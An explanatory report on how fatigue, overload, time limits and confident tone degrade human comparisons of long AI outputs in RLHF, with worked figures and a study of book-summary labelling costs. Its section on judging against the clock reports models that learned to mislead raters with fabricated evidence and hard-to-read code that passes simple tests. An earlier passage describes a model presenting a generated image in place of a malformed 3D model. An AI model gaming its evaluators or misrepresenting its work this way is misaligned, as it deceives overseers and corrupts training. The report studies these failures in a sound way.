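# Rater fatigue and the quality of human comparisons of long AI outputs

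## What raters do when they compare two outputs

A rater is a person who judges the outputs of AI language models for training or evaluation. The rater reads a request and two outputs that a model produced in response, called candidates, and picks the better one. Each pick is called a comparison. Developers collect tens of thousands of comparisons for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that rewards a model for producing what people prefer. They also use comparisons to evaluate finished models, by counting which model's outputs win more often.

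Both uses require raters to be able to tell which candidate is better. Researchers developed the method using video clips of a second or two and summaries of a few dozen words. Models now produce research reports, code changes across many files, and traces, which are full records of an AI agent's steps, tool calls and results on a task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that researches online, analyses scientific data and builds websites, and works for roughly 40 minutes per task on a test of computer use. A rater may need hours to judge such work properly.

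### How a verdict becomes training

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train simulated robots and players of Atari games without writing down a scoring rule. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which they preferred. The average answer took three to five seconds. A separate neural network, the reward model, then learned to predict these answers. It gives each candidate a score r, and the gap between two scores fixes the predicted chance that a person would choose A over B:

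P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If two outputs have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring output's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model that produces the outputs so that they score highly. The reward model scores most of the outputs in place of a rater, so human feedback on less than 1% of the model's behaviour was enough. The researchers used 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, to train a simulated robot to do backflips.

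The reward model's only information about quality comes from raters' choices. If raters favour some surface feature, the reward model learns to score it higher, and reinforcement learning then produces more of it. Singhal, Xu and colleagues showed this for length in *A Long Way to Go* (2023).

A demonstration is an answer that a person writes from scratch for a model to imitate. The model trains directly on that text, without a reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used both demonstrations and comparisons to build InstructGPT, an early assistant. About 40 contractors supplied demonstrations for a training set of some 13,000 prompts. For another set of 33,000 prompts, raters ranked four to nine candidate outputs per prompt, and each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. Raters preferred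 the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

When a person edits a candidate output, the corrected text can serve as a demonstration. The pair of old and new texts also implies a comparison, because people edit to improve. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, mention a similar early approach, in which developers asked people what a dialogue system should have said instead and continued training it on the replies.

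### The premise that judging is easier than doing

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives a reason to ask people for verdicts, even though a page of writing carries much more information. It explicitly assumes that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". If that is true, people can train a model to do things they could not do themselves. Most people could not compose a film score, but many could tell which of two suits a scene. A model trained on demonstrations will typically not end up far better than the people it learns from.

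The usual argument that judging a text is easier than writing one is that a writer has to find, among a vast number of possible texts, one that meets every requirement at once, whereas judges only have to check the text they are given. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) makes this argument and adds that anyone who can check a text can also, in principle, produce one by proposing candidates and testing each, so the difference between the two jobs is the effort of the search.

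But search is only part of the work. Leike and colleagues allowed that "easier" might mean less labour or fewer insights, and with long outputs the two can differ. Judging a forty-page market analysis surely takes less ingenuity than writing one, but it may not take much less time, because the rater has to read two of them, check the figures in each and notice what is missing. Reading may also not be enough to judge quality. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a review of AI systems that carry out research, warns that fluent prose can conceal weak reasoning. It cites a study in which AI-generated research ideas lost more of their apparent merit than human ideas did when researchers carried them out.

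Leike and colleagues assumed that checking an answer is easier than producing it, but they made an exception for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer can mean working it out. They thought the assumption holds again once the model must also explain its answer, since an explanation is typically easier to check than to produce. That seems right for a one-page proof but is much less obvious for an explanation that runs to hundreds of steps. For explanations that long, the assumption has to be tested task by task, by comparing the hours needed to check the work with the hours needed to produce it.

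The time a rater needs depends on whether the source material or the candidates are long. Source material is whatever a rater must know to judge a candidate, such as the book behind a summary or the codebase behind a code change. If the source is a novel and the candidates are one-paragraph summaries, the rater reads the novel once and can then judge many summaries quickly. Ziegler and colleagues showed raters four candidates at a time for this reason. When the candidates themselves are long, most of this time saving disappears because each additional candidate is another long document to read. A long source adds work for both raters and people who write demonstrations, since both must know the material. Long candidates also require a rater to read two long documents for each comparison, while a the writer of a demonstration produces only one.

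Christiano and colleagues saw this on a small scale with their video clips. Raters spent a while just working out what was happening in very short clips, but for longer clips, judging time rose roughly in line with length. The reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. In *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, experts compared finished deliverables from their own occupations. Each comparison took over an hour on average, around a thousand times as long as a comparison of the robot clips.

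### Fatigue, overload and shortcuts

A rater can reach a bad verdict for several reasons, and a cure for one may do nothing for another.

Fatigue is a decline in the quality of a rater's judgments over a session or a project. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible case. Three students labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana as positive, negative or neutral, with two rarer labels for the remainder. Their agreement was measured by kappa, which corrects for chance so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would give. It fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Runs of identical labels grew longer over the same period, most clearly for two of the students, as one would expect if they were paying less attention. The amount of text can't explain the decline, because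 tweets are short and longer ones produced hardly more disagreement. But tiredness is only one possible cause, and scheduling could be another. Kappa was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of each other and 0.65 when more than a day separated them, and the later batches stretched over a period of tests and deadlines.

Overload is poor judgment of a single item because the item holds more than even a fresh rater can read or keep in mind. For example, a rater might start the morning with two sixty-page reports, one of which gives a growth rate on page 12 that contradicts a table on page 47. By the time the rater reaches the table, they have forgotten the earlier figure, so they choose the flawed report. A break would not have helped, but taking notes might have. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five outputs per prompt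 but showed raters only two at once, because they expected that all five would overload raters and lower their engagement.

Some raters take shortcuts even when they could judge more carefully. Ziegler and colleagues hired raters through a labelling company to choose between summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. The instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying. Checking whether a summary's sentences appear in the source is very fast, and some raters seem to have relied on it. The trained model copied 98% of the sentences in its news summaries, and 71% in its Reddit summaries, whole from the source. Raters preferred these to summaries that people had written 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. The copied summaries were mostly accurate, and copying may be the easiest way to be accurate, but the researchers acknowledge that this does not explain why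 raters liked them so much better than the human ones. They concluded that raters had been judging something other than the quality they wanted the model to learn.

Raters can misjudge a large deliverable when they check only part of it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a design job for which GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom. The picture came from an image generator rather than from the 3D model, which was untextured and malformed. A rater who looked at the picture without opening the model file would have badly misjudged the work.

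Overloaded raters tend to take shortcuts because they can't read everything but still have to choose. Pay, instructions and spot checks may help if the rater could have reached a better verdict in the time available, but otherwise the task has to change.

### Time, agreement and accuracy

Evidence about raters comes mainly as measurements of how long they take, how often they agree and how often they are right.

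The time a rater spends on a comparison shows how much labour the verdict took and limits how much the rater can have read. At 250 words a minute, two reports of 10,000 words each take 80 minutes to read, so a rater who decides after ten minutes can have read only about an eighth of them. Beyond that, speed is a poor guide to quality. The students labelling tweets went from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but this change did not match the fall in their agreement.

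Agreement is how often two raters give the same verdict on the same pair. It is popular because nobody needs to know the right answer in order to compute it. Suppose each of two raters is right with probability p, independently of the other. Both are right with probability p². Both are wrong with probability (1−p)², and since there are only two options, two wrong raters have made the same choice. So

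agreement = p² + (1−p)²

With p = 0.8 this is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. If guessing would produce 50% agreement, kappa works out as (2p−1)².

| Accuracy of each rater | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 52% | 0.04 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.16 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.64 |

Quite good raters can therefore have agreement rates that look mediocre. Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which by the formula implies an accuracy of about 84%. The experts in *GDPval* agreed 71% of the time, which implies an accuracy of about 82%.

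Those figures are best read as upper limits on accuracy, because the formula assumes independent errors. Any bias that raters share raises their agreement without making them more accurate. For example, if the better output is obvious in 80 of 100 pairs, but in the other 20 the worse output is written so confidently that every rater prefers it, accuracy is still 80% but agreement is 100%.

Hosking and colleagues found a bias of roughly this kind. Their raters were paying attention, and when one of two outputs answered a different prompt, they marked it down more than 97% of the time. They also agreed reasonably well on whether an output contained factual errors, at 0.64 on a chance-corrected scale. In a further experiment, the researchers instructed models to answer more or less assertively and carefully checked a subset of 300 outputs themselves. They found that raters had missed factual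 errors overall, and had missed more of them in answers that sounded assertive. The researchers concede that their own checks were not strictly unbiased, but those checks are a better guide to the facts than the raters' agreement with each other.

Adding raters removes only the errors they don't share. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, found that a majority of three raters matched the researchers' choices 77% of the time, against 72% for a single rater. If all errors were independent and the researchers were no more accurate than the raters, the expected figure would be about 78%, so much of the error on these short summaries looks like noise that averages away. That may not hold elsewhere. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could push many raters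 in the same direction, creating a bias that neither averaging nor agreement checks would remove or reveal. They have not yet tested this hypothesis, but they set out a plan for doing so. Evaluation may not catch such a bias either, because developers usually test a reward model with the same human approval used to train it, as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out.

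Accuracy is how often a verdict matches a known right answer or a known order of quality, but either can be hard to establish. Stiennon and colleagues assessed "labeler accuracy" by asking whether raters preferred the same summary as the researchers. On one subset, raters did so 77% of the time, but the researchers agreed among themselves only 73% of the time, which makes them a rather unreliable standard. Their agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons, which suggests that many of their disagreements were slips or oversights.

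Raters disagree on some questions that have no right answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer such questions without holding a real opinion, or make one up on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of personalised answers again after three days, and chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. If someone's preference between two answers changes within a week, there may be no right verdict for that pair. Accuracy means most for errors that don't depend on the rater's preferences, such as a bug in a code change.

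## Attention, tiredness and time limits in a rating session

Raters often choose between two answers without reading either to the end, even when the answers are only a paragraph or two long. This does little harm if the unread part would not have changed their choice. That is harder to assume with long outputs, and raters may also be tired or short of time when reading them.

### How much of a text raters read

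In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked what raters looked at by blurring all the text on the screen, so that raters had to move the mouse over the words to read them. The software logged how long the pointer rested on each word and counted the word as read after 160 milliseconds. Earlier psychology research had found that this method records much the same reading patterns as an eye tracker, but some raters in a pilot complained that it slowed them down.

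Three hundred native English speakers, recruited online, each judged ten pairs of chatbot answers, so three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs. The researchers left out the longest tenth of the items to reduce the burden on raters, so a prompt and its two answers averaged 356 words and never exceeded 825.

Raters read about 58% of the words. Some of this skipping is harmless, since fluent readers pass over words like "a" and "the". But raters also skipped more words towards the ends of the answers, especially in the answer they went on to reject. Many seem to have made up their minds partway through and stopped reading.

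Skimming was not associated with disagreement between raters. Coverage was 58% among raters who agreed with each other and 57% among those who did not, a difference that chance could easily explain. de Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming does not necessarily make the verdicts worse. That seems a fair reading of these data, but there are two reasons not to rely on it much.

Two raters who both stop before the last paragraph can agree and still miss an error in it. The study had no correct answers to check its raters' choices against. Its raters matched the dataset's existing label 59% of the time, but that label was only another person's preference.

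Raters also decided for themselves how much to read. Careful raters stop early when one answer is plainly worse, while careless raters stop early on every pair. Reading less would therefore go with more agreement when the pair is easy and less agreement when the rater is careless, and the two effects could cancel out. An experiment that assigned some raters to read everything and others to read half would separate these effects.

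Rereading was a better indicator of agreement between raters than coverage was. In 54% of trials, raters returned to a part they had already left, most often in the answer they ended up choosing, and raters who agreed with each other did more of this rereading. Raters who switched back and forth between the two answers disagreed more often. Those who disagreed also read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315 for those who agreed. The slower reading probably reflects harder pairs, so a project that treated it as a sign of care might just be selecting the pairs that raters found difficult.

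It is unclear how much of this carries over to long documents. Raters may return to earlier passages less often, because finding one again in a 10,000-word report can take minutes rather than seconds. Skipping also matters more when the quality of a document depends on whether distant passages fit together. If two distant passages contradict each other, a rater who reads a random 58% of the pages has about a 34% chance (0.58 × 0.58) of reading both. A rater who stops after the first 58% would miss every contradiction that involves the remaining pages.

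### Decline over a session or a project

As agreement fell among three students labelling tweets in Setswana, Abdulmumin and colleagues looked for signs that the students had begun labelling without thinking. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. Two of the students produced more runs of five or longer from the fifth batch onwards, which is also where agreement fell most steeply, from a kappa of 0.82 to 0.64.

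Longer runs could well mean less attention, but they also depend on the mix of tweets. If three labels with shares p₁, p₂ and p₃ come in random order, the average run is

average run length = 1 / (1 − p₁² − p₂² − p₃²)

If three labels are equally common and the tweets come in random order, the average run of identical labels is 1.5 tweets long. With the finished dataset's mix of roughly 43% neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive, the average is 1.62. In a batch with 50% neutral, 45% negative and 5% positive tweets, it would be 1.83, even if the students read every tweet with full attention. A late batch with few positive tweets could therefore produce most of the observed change.

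The fall in agreement doesn't have this problem, but scheduling could also explain it, since the average gap between the students' labels for a tweet grew from less than a day in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the seventh. The near-perfect agreement on tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another is a little suspicious, because most disagreements concerned the line between negative and neutral, which the researchers consider ambiguous in Setswana political talk. The labelling tool hid the students' answers from one another, but students working at the same time may have talked. If they did, the early agreement was too high, and the later figures are closer to what independent raters would produce.

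*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used a task closer to the usual job of comparing two outputs. Seven undergraduates in English and psychology compared 60 pairs of AI-written stories, each story about 500 words long. One story in each pair came from a model trained to reason at length before answering. For each pair, the raters gave an overall preference and five other judgments on qualities such as empathy and narrative complexity. They had a week to finish and received $100 each.

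The median time per pair was 5.2 minutes, which is plausible, since reading two such stories at 250 words a minute takes a little over four. Individual raters' medians ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The fastest rater would have had to read at nearly 600 words a minute to finish both stories in 108 seconds. The researchers kept this rater's verdicts because the rater was an English major and a professional reader.

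The study looked for fatigue by plotting each rater's times in the order they did the work and fitting a trend line for each of the seven raters. It describes the pace as stable throughout, and the fastest rater's pace as highly consistent, with no sign of rushing. In a survey afterwards, four raters reported no fatigue. Of the three who reported fatigue, one said it would have changed their verdicts and two said it might have.

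A steady pace is weak evidence that a rater's judgment hasn't changed. The students labelling tweets had already stopped speeding up when their agreement dropped, so a timing chart would not have shown the change. Self-reports aren't much better, because raters may not notice when their attention slips. Even so, three of seven raters reported fatigue after about five hours of work spread over a week.

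The researchers also removed one rater at a time and found that the reasoning models' share of votes, 55.2% overall, never changed by more than 4.1 percentage points. No single person therefore drove the result, but this check would not identify an inattentive rater. Someone who chose at random would have voted for the reasoning models about half the time, and removing that person would have changed the share by only 0.9 points.

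Two raters in the study gave the same overall preference only 51.9% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The researchers attribute this to differences in taste, and they have some evidence. All seven raters agreed on three of the story pairs. For six of the seven, overall preferences also tended to match their ratings on at least one of the five qualities (kappa 0.47 to 0.83), which random clicking would not produce. But a tired rater could be just as consistent by picking a favourite after a few paragraphs and then marking it as better on everything. Taste is probably the main explanation, since the stories were close in quality, but these checks can't rule out some loss of attention.

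A direct test of fatigue would use pairs in which one candidate is known to be better, present them in random order, and compare raters' accuracy early and late in a session. A researcher would need about 290 early comparisons and 290 late ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% at the 5% significance level. That would take roughly 50 hours of rating for story pairs, and nearly 600 hours of experts' time for the professional deliverables in *GDPval*, where each comparison takes over an hour.

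A rater who spends an hour on each comparison finishes perhaps seven in a day. The rater can tire during a single comparison and may read the second document less carefully. De Langis and colleagues found no preference for the first or second answer, but their raters needed only a minute or two per pair.

Distress may also cause drift. The hypothesis that stressful conditions push raters in the same direction is untested, and checking some of its five predictions would require proprietary data.

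### Judging against the clock

A time limit can force even a fresh, attentive rater to leave most of the material unread. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to check, under time limits, outputs from models before and after reinforcement learning. The raters judged each output as right or wrong instead of comparing outputs, but every output had a known correct verdict.

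The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. The researchers hired 35 native English speakers, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each rater saw a passage, a question, two possible answers, and the answer a model chose with its argument for it, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words. At 250 words a minute, a passage that long takes 15 minutes to read, so the raters had time for about a fifth of it. They typically used the full three minutes.

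The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could write their own test cases and run the code.

The models were trained with three rewards. Two were reward models for the question task, one built from people's evaluations of similar answers and the other from general chatbot preferences. The third rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests for its problem, because a pilot had shown that raters mostly relied on a few simple tests. The table gives the share of all verdicts that were wrong and the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that raters approved.

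| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before training | Wrong verdicts, after | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The paper's summary reports that false positives rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS, where both figures are percentage points. In relative terms, raters approved wrong outputs about 60% more often than before on both. Meanwhile, the models hardly improved at the tasks.

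The raters kept trying, spending slightly longer on the programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But its wrong programs were more tangled and had fewer helper functions, which made them hard to follow. Raters therefore relied on tests, which the programs often passed. On the question task, the trained model produced more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers.

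Wen and colleagues presented this as an unintended result that standard RLHF can produce. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that. They examined the code and found that, on the question task, the reward model was not given the passage, so it could score only how convincing an argument sounded. The model in training received only the first 482 tokens of each passage, which in about 88% of cases was too little to determine the right answer. It could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and persuasion was the obvious way to score well.

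They then reran the training with the general reward, but gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before it answered. Accuracy rose to over 70%, whereas the original training had not improved it. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but it did not repeat the telling pattern in the original, where accuracy fell as reward rose. So the shortened passages don't fully explain the original result, which also seems to depend on the choice of model or prompt.

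Chandna and colleagues' critique is also limited, since they reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human ratings. They found that training in the programming task had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and capped programs at 384 tokens. This may have encouraged dense code, but they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect in that task. They also accept the general claim that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

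Wen and colleagues replied that they used a weak reward model deliberately, to stand in for real raters, who cannot check a long source in the time they have. They added that many developers shorten inputs to save computing power, and that they had never instructed or rewarded a model to deceive people. The first point has some merit, since a rater with three minutes to check a long passage is in a similar position to a reward model that is never given the passage. But it does not justify hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer. A developer who wants correct answers would give that model the full passage, and the rerun suggests that the model would then learn to use it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what ordinary training does to models.

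The study remains useful evidence about raters because people did approve the outputs, and the dispute concerns how those outputs came about. Even before the reinforcement learning, raters with three minutes were wrong 41% to 43% of the time on two-option questions, where guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. Raters with ten minutes misjudged 31% of the programs. It is uncertain how many of these errors were due to the time limits, because each task had a single limit and no group worked without one. The questions were at least answerable, since the dataset's correct answers came from several people who worked without a limit.

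### Confident wording

Raters who can't check an output's facts still notice its tone. Hosking and colleagues found that raters missed more factual errors in assertive outputs. One group of raters marked errors, another scored overall quality and a third scored how assertive the outputs sounded. The outputs were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, which are much shorter than a report.

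When models were told to be cautious, as if unfamiliar with the topic, raters thought their answers contained more factual errors than answers written without any instruction about tone. The researchers' own checks found fewer errors in the cautious answers, which tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The cautious instruction also made refusals much more common, but the researchers had already excluded them, so refusals don't explain the difference.

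Complicated language did not have this effect on raters' estimates of factual errors. Overall quality scores also correlated with perceived assertiveness (0.68), though better answers may sound more assured. In an attention check, raters marked answers that belonged to a different prompt as less factual, even though the mismatch had no bearing on whether the statements were true. They seem to have let a general impression of the answer influence their specific judgments.

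The effect on a comparison depends on whether the two candidates differ in tone. Suppose a rater judges each candidate separately, approves a right one with probability a and a wrong one with probability f, and tosses a coin if the two verdicts are the same. When one candidate is right and the other wrong, the chance of choosing the right one is

accuracy = 1/2 + (a − f)/2

If a rater approves 70% of correct answers (a) and 30% of wrong ones (f), the rater chooses correctly in 70% of comparisons. When both answers sound equally confident, a and f may rise together, and accuracy does not change. If only the wrong answer sounds confident, and this raises f by 24 points, as in Wen and colleagues' question task, accuracy falls to 58%. If the correct answer also expresses some doubt, and this lowers a by ten points, accuracy falls to 53%. A reward model trained on such choices would get little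 signal favouring the correct answer.

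## Summaries of whole books: reading time against writing time

Reading a novel takes far longer than comparing two summaries of it or writing one. OpenAI measured this in a project where the same trained raters compared summaries of novels and wrote their own. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) reports how long each task took and how much each kind of label improved the model.

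The model in OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) is long out of date. It belonged to the GPT-3 family and could take in only 2,048 tokens (word fragments), or about 1,500 words, at once. According to the paper, people who had read the books gave 5% of the model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7, roughly the average for human-written summaries. Newer models accept a whole novel in one prompt, as *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) showed with 25 classics.

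Recent models' summaries of books still have faults. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton et al., 2026) compared summaries of 150 novels by nine such models with the plot summaries on Wikipedia, and found that the models gave more weight to the endings. The raters in 2021 had noticed the opposite fault, a tendency to dwell on earlier material. A rater needs to know the whole book to spot either fault, and reading it takes as long as it did in 2021.

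### Splitting a book into passages

The model could not process a whole book at once, and raters could not read one for every label, so Wu and colleagues divided the task. A program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens, or 450 words. The model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens, with earlier summaries as context so it could follow the story. The program then joined 10 to 13 of these summaries into a new text for the model to summarise. Joining and summarising continued until one summary of the book remained, usually after three rounds of joining.

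Raters could supply a label at any point in this process. For a passage they read the original text, and for a higher-level summary they read only the joined summaries below it. They were instructed to judge a candidate only against the text in front of them. This cut the job from more than 12 hours to minutes.

The drawback of splitting a book is that raters can miss mistakes that only the wider context would reveal. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but the model had only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. A rater with only the passage might well accept that, and a rater one level up would have to treat the proposal as fact. Splitting can also lose a theme that builds gradually, such as a growing resentment, if each detail is too minor to appear in a chapter summary. Whole-book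 summaries scored significantly lower than the summaries at any single step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating across steps.

Raters also agreed with each other less often when the joined summaries they were given as input seemed less coherent to them, though Wu and colleagues give no figures for this. Training on every level of the process worked no better than training only on the opening passages of each book and the first summary that joined them. The researchers could not fully explain this result, but they suggest noisy comparisons at the higher levels, poor tuning and a bad mix of tasks as possible reasons.

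### Minutes for a passage

Wu and colleagues estimate that a rater needed 2.5 minutes to read a passage, 4 minutes to write a summary of it and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. The reading time implies a speed of about 180 words a minute, though raters may have spent some of it on the earlier summaries.

| Label | Reading (minutes) | Writing or comparing (minutes) | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
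| One demonstration | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| One comparison | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Each of three comparisons on the same passage | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

Comparing takes less than half as long as writing, but both require the same reading, so a single comparison takes only about 40% less time than a demonstration. If the rater makes three comparisons after one reading, each takes about 2.3 minutes, just over a third as long as a demonstration. In practice, raters averaged 1.8 minutes per comparison. They typically compared every pair among three summaries, so they probably saved time by reading each summary once instead of twice.

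Three comparisons made this way carry slightly less information than three separate ones, because a rater who prefers A to B and B to C will almost always prefer A to C. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so three separate comparisons could carry up to 3 bits. Three summaries have six possible orders, so a ranking of them carries at most log₂(6), or 2.58 bits. The loss grows with the number of candidates. Some InstructGPT raters ranked nine outputs at once, which gives 36 pairs but at most log₂(9!), or about 18.5 bits.

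Wu and colleagues report similar results at every level of the process. They say a demonstration generally took 10 to 15 minutes and a set of three comparisons took the same, so each comparison took three to five minutes. Since their estimates for passages are lower, these times presumably apply to the higher levels, where the joined summaries could run to more than 1,000 words.

Another OpenAI project, *WebGPT* (2021), found a similar time saving without splitting the task. People either answered a question by searching the web, which took about 15 minutes, or compared two such answers along with their references, which took about 10 minutes, a third less.

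### Hours for a book

Wu and colleagues' raters took over 12 hours on average to read a whole book and over an hour more to write a summary. The researchers do not report how long raters took to compare two summaries after reading the book. Assuming 10 minutes, reading and comparing would take about 12.2 hours, and reading and writing about 13. Comparing would be about six times as fast as writing, but would save only about 6% of the total time.

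The advantage returns if the rater makes several comparisons after one reading. Three summaries give three pairs, and five summaries give ten.

| Labels from one reading | Hours per comparison | Hours per demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.2 | 13.0 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

The right-hand column assumes that one reader can write three or ten useful summaries of the same book. Wu and colleagues found it difficult to get several distinct summaries from one person. They also tried collecting several demonstrations for the same passage, but stopped because the demonstrations were so similar. A developer's actual choice may therefore be between comparisons at 1.4 hours and demonstrations at 13 hours.

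*SQuALITY* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2022) also spread writers' reading time over several summaries. Hired writers read stories of 3,000 to 6,000 words, which took 20 to 40 minutes, and wrote five summaries of each. One covered the plot, and the other four each answered a different question about the story. Reading and writing together took 40 to 120 minutes, or 8 to 24 minutes per summary.

Each writer then ranked three other people's summaries for each of the five questions, for a total of 15 comparisons. This took 20 to 30 minutes, including time to mark errors and write feedback, so each comparison took two minutes or less. The writers already knew the story; a newcomer would have needed roughly three to five minutes per comparison, because they would have had to read it first. Sharing the reading greatly reduced the time per demonstration, but a comparison still took only a fifth to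 a third as long.

The figures that make 10 minutes look reasonable for comparing two book summaries come from tasks with much shorter sources. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired people who had already read a recent novel for pleasure. Each person checked five AI-written summaries of the novel, claim by claim, with the text at hand. This took about 11 hours on average, or 2.2 hours per summary. At that rate, comparing two summaries would take 4.4 hours after the reading. The total would be 16.4 hours, more than the 13 hours needed to write a summary from scratch.

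Those readers spent over five minutes on each claim, but they did more than a comparison requires, because they also had to explain their verdicts and find supporting quotations. Some said they knew at once whether a claim about a theme was true but struggled to find a passage that proved it. Each summary contained about 24 claims, so checking two summaries in less than the hour it takes to write one would leave a rater just over a minute per claim. That seems tight, since half of the false claims that the researchers classified required indirect reasoning to refute. A person who writes a summary can also make mistakes, and the one-hour figure probably allows little time for checking.

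Raters can check a pair faster when the two summaries differ in only a few places. *LongNovel* (2026) describes a test set for detecting errors in summaries of novels, partly built by inserting errors into sound summaries. Two people checked 204 summaries by comparing a flawed one with a sound one and consulting the source. Their agreement on which summaries contained errors was 0.90. Two summaries that a model writes independently usually differ throughout, so comparing them helps less in finding an error.

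Ten minutes is therefore plausibly enough for someone who remembers the book well to form an overall impression of a summary, but probably too little to check the facts. How much time raters save by comparing summaries instead of writing them depends on which of these the developer wants.

### Agreement and length

To evaluate the finished model, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books from 2020 and had two raters read each one and write their own summaries before scoring the model's. The two raters agreed on which of two model summaries was better nearly 80% of the time, which would imply an accuracy of about 89% if their errors were independent.

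That agreement rate is higher than the 73% among *WebGPT*'s raters, even though the source was a whole book. The raters had read the whole book and had already decided what a summary should include. The summaries also came from models of two sizes, trained in several ways, so many pairs probably differed a lot in quality. Raters might well agree less often when comparing two summaries from one good model.

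In *SQuALITY*, reviewers agreed with the combined ranking on 76% of pairs. This figure is somewhat inflated because the combined ranking included each reviewer's own votes.

Length can also distort comparisons of summaries. In OpenAI's earlier work on Reddit posts, Stiennon and colleagues found that the model had learned to write longer summaries than people did. After they controlled for length, raters' preference for the model's summaries fell by about 5 points, to around 65%. Length also accounted for about a third of the advantage of training on comparisons over training on demonstrations alone.

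Wu and colleagues responded by telling raters to judge each summary against its own length budget. Given one summary of 100 tokens and another of 200, raters were to choose the one that made better use of its budget. The researchers report that length then had an insignificant effect on judgments of quality. The instruction is promising, but they did not compare raters who received it with raters who did not. They also capped summaries at 128 to 384 tokens, depending on the level, which limited how much length could affect judgments.

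A length budget also doesn't determine how long a summary should be. A perfect paragraph and a perfect page would tie, so the developer has to set the length separately.

### What each kind of label taught the model

The time a label takes has to be weighed against how much the model learns from it. Wu and colleagues made this comparison on passage summaries with a 6-billion-parameter model. They trained versions of it on about 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 demonstrations. They then trained the first two further, each on a roughly equal number of comparisons, using a reward model and one round of reinforcement learning. In the table, the raters' time is estimated at 6.5 minutes per demonstration and 1.8 minutes per comparison.

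| Total labels | Hours, all demonstrations | Hours, half comparisons | Better summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,083 | 692 | About equal |
| 20,000 | 2,167 | 1,383 | Half comparisons |

Per label, comparisons were about as useful as further demonstrations after the model had learned from 5,000 demonstrations, and clearly more useful after 10,000. They also took less time than demonstrations. Every run with comparisons started from demonstrations, so the experiment can't show how well comparisons would work alone.

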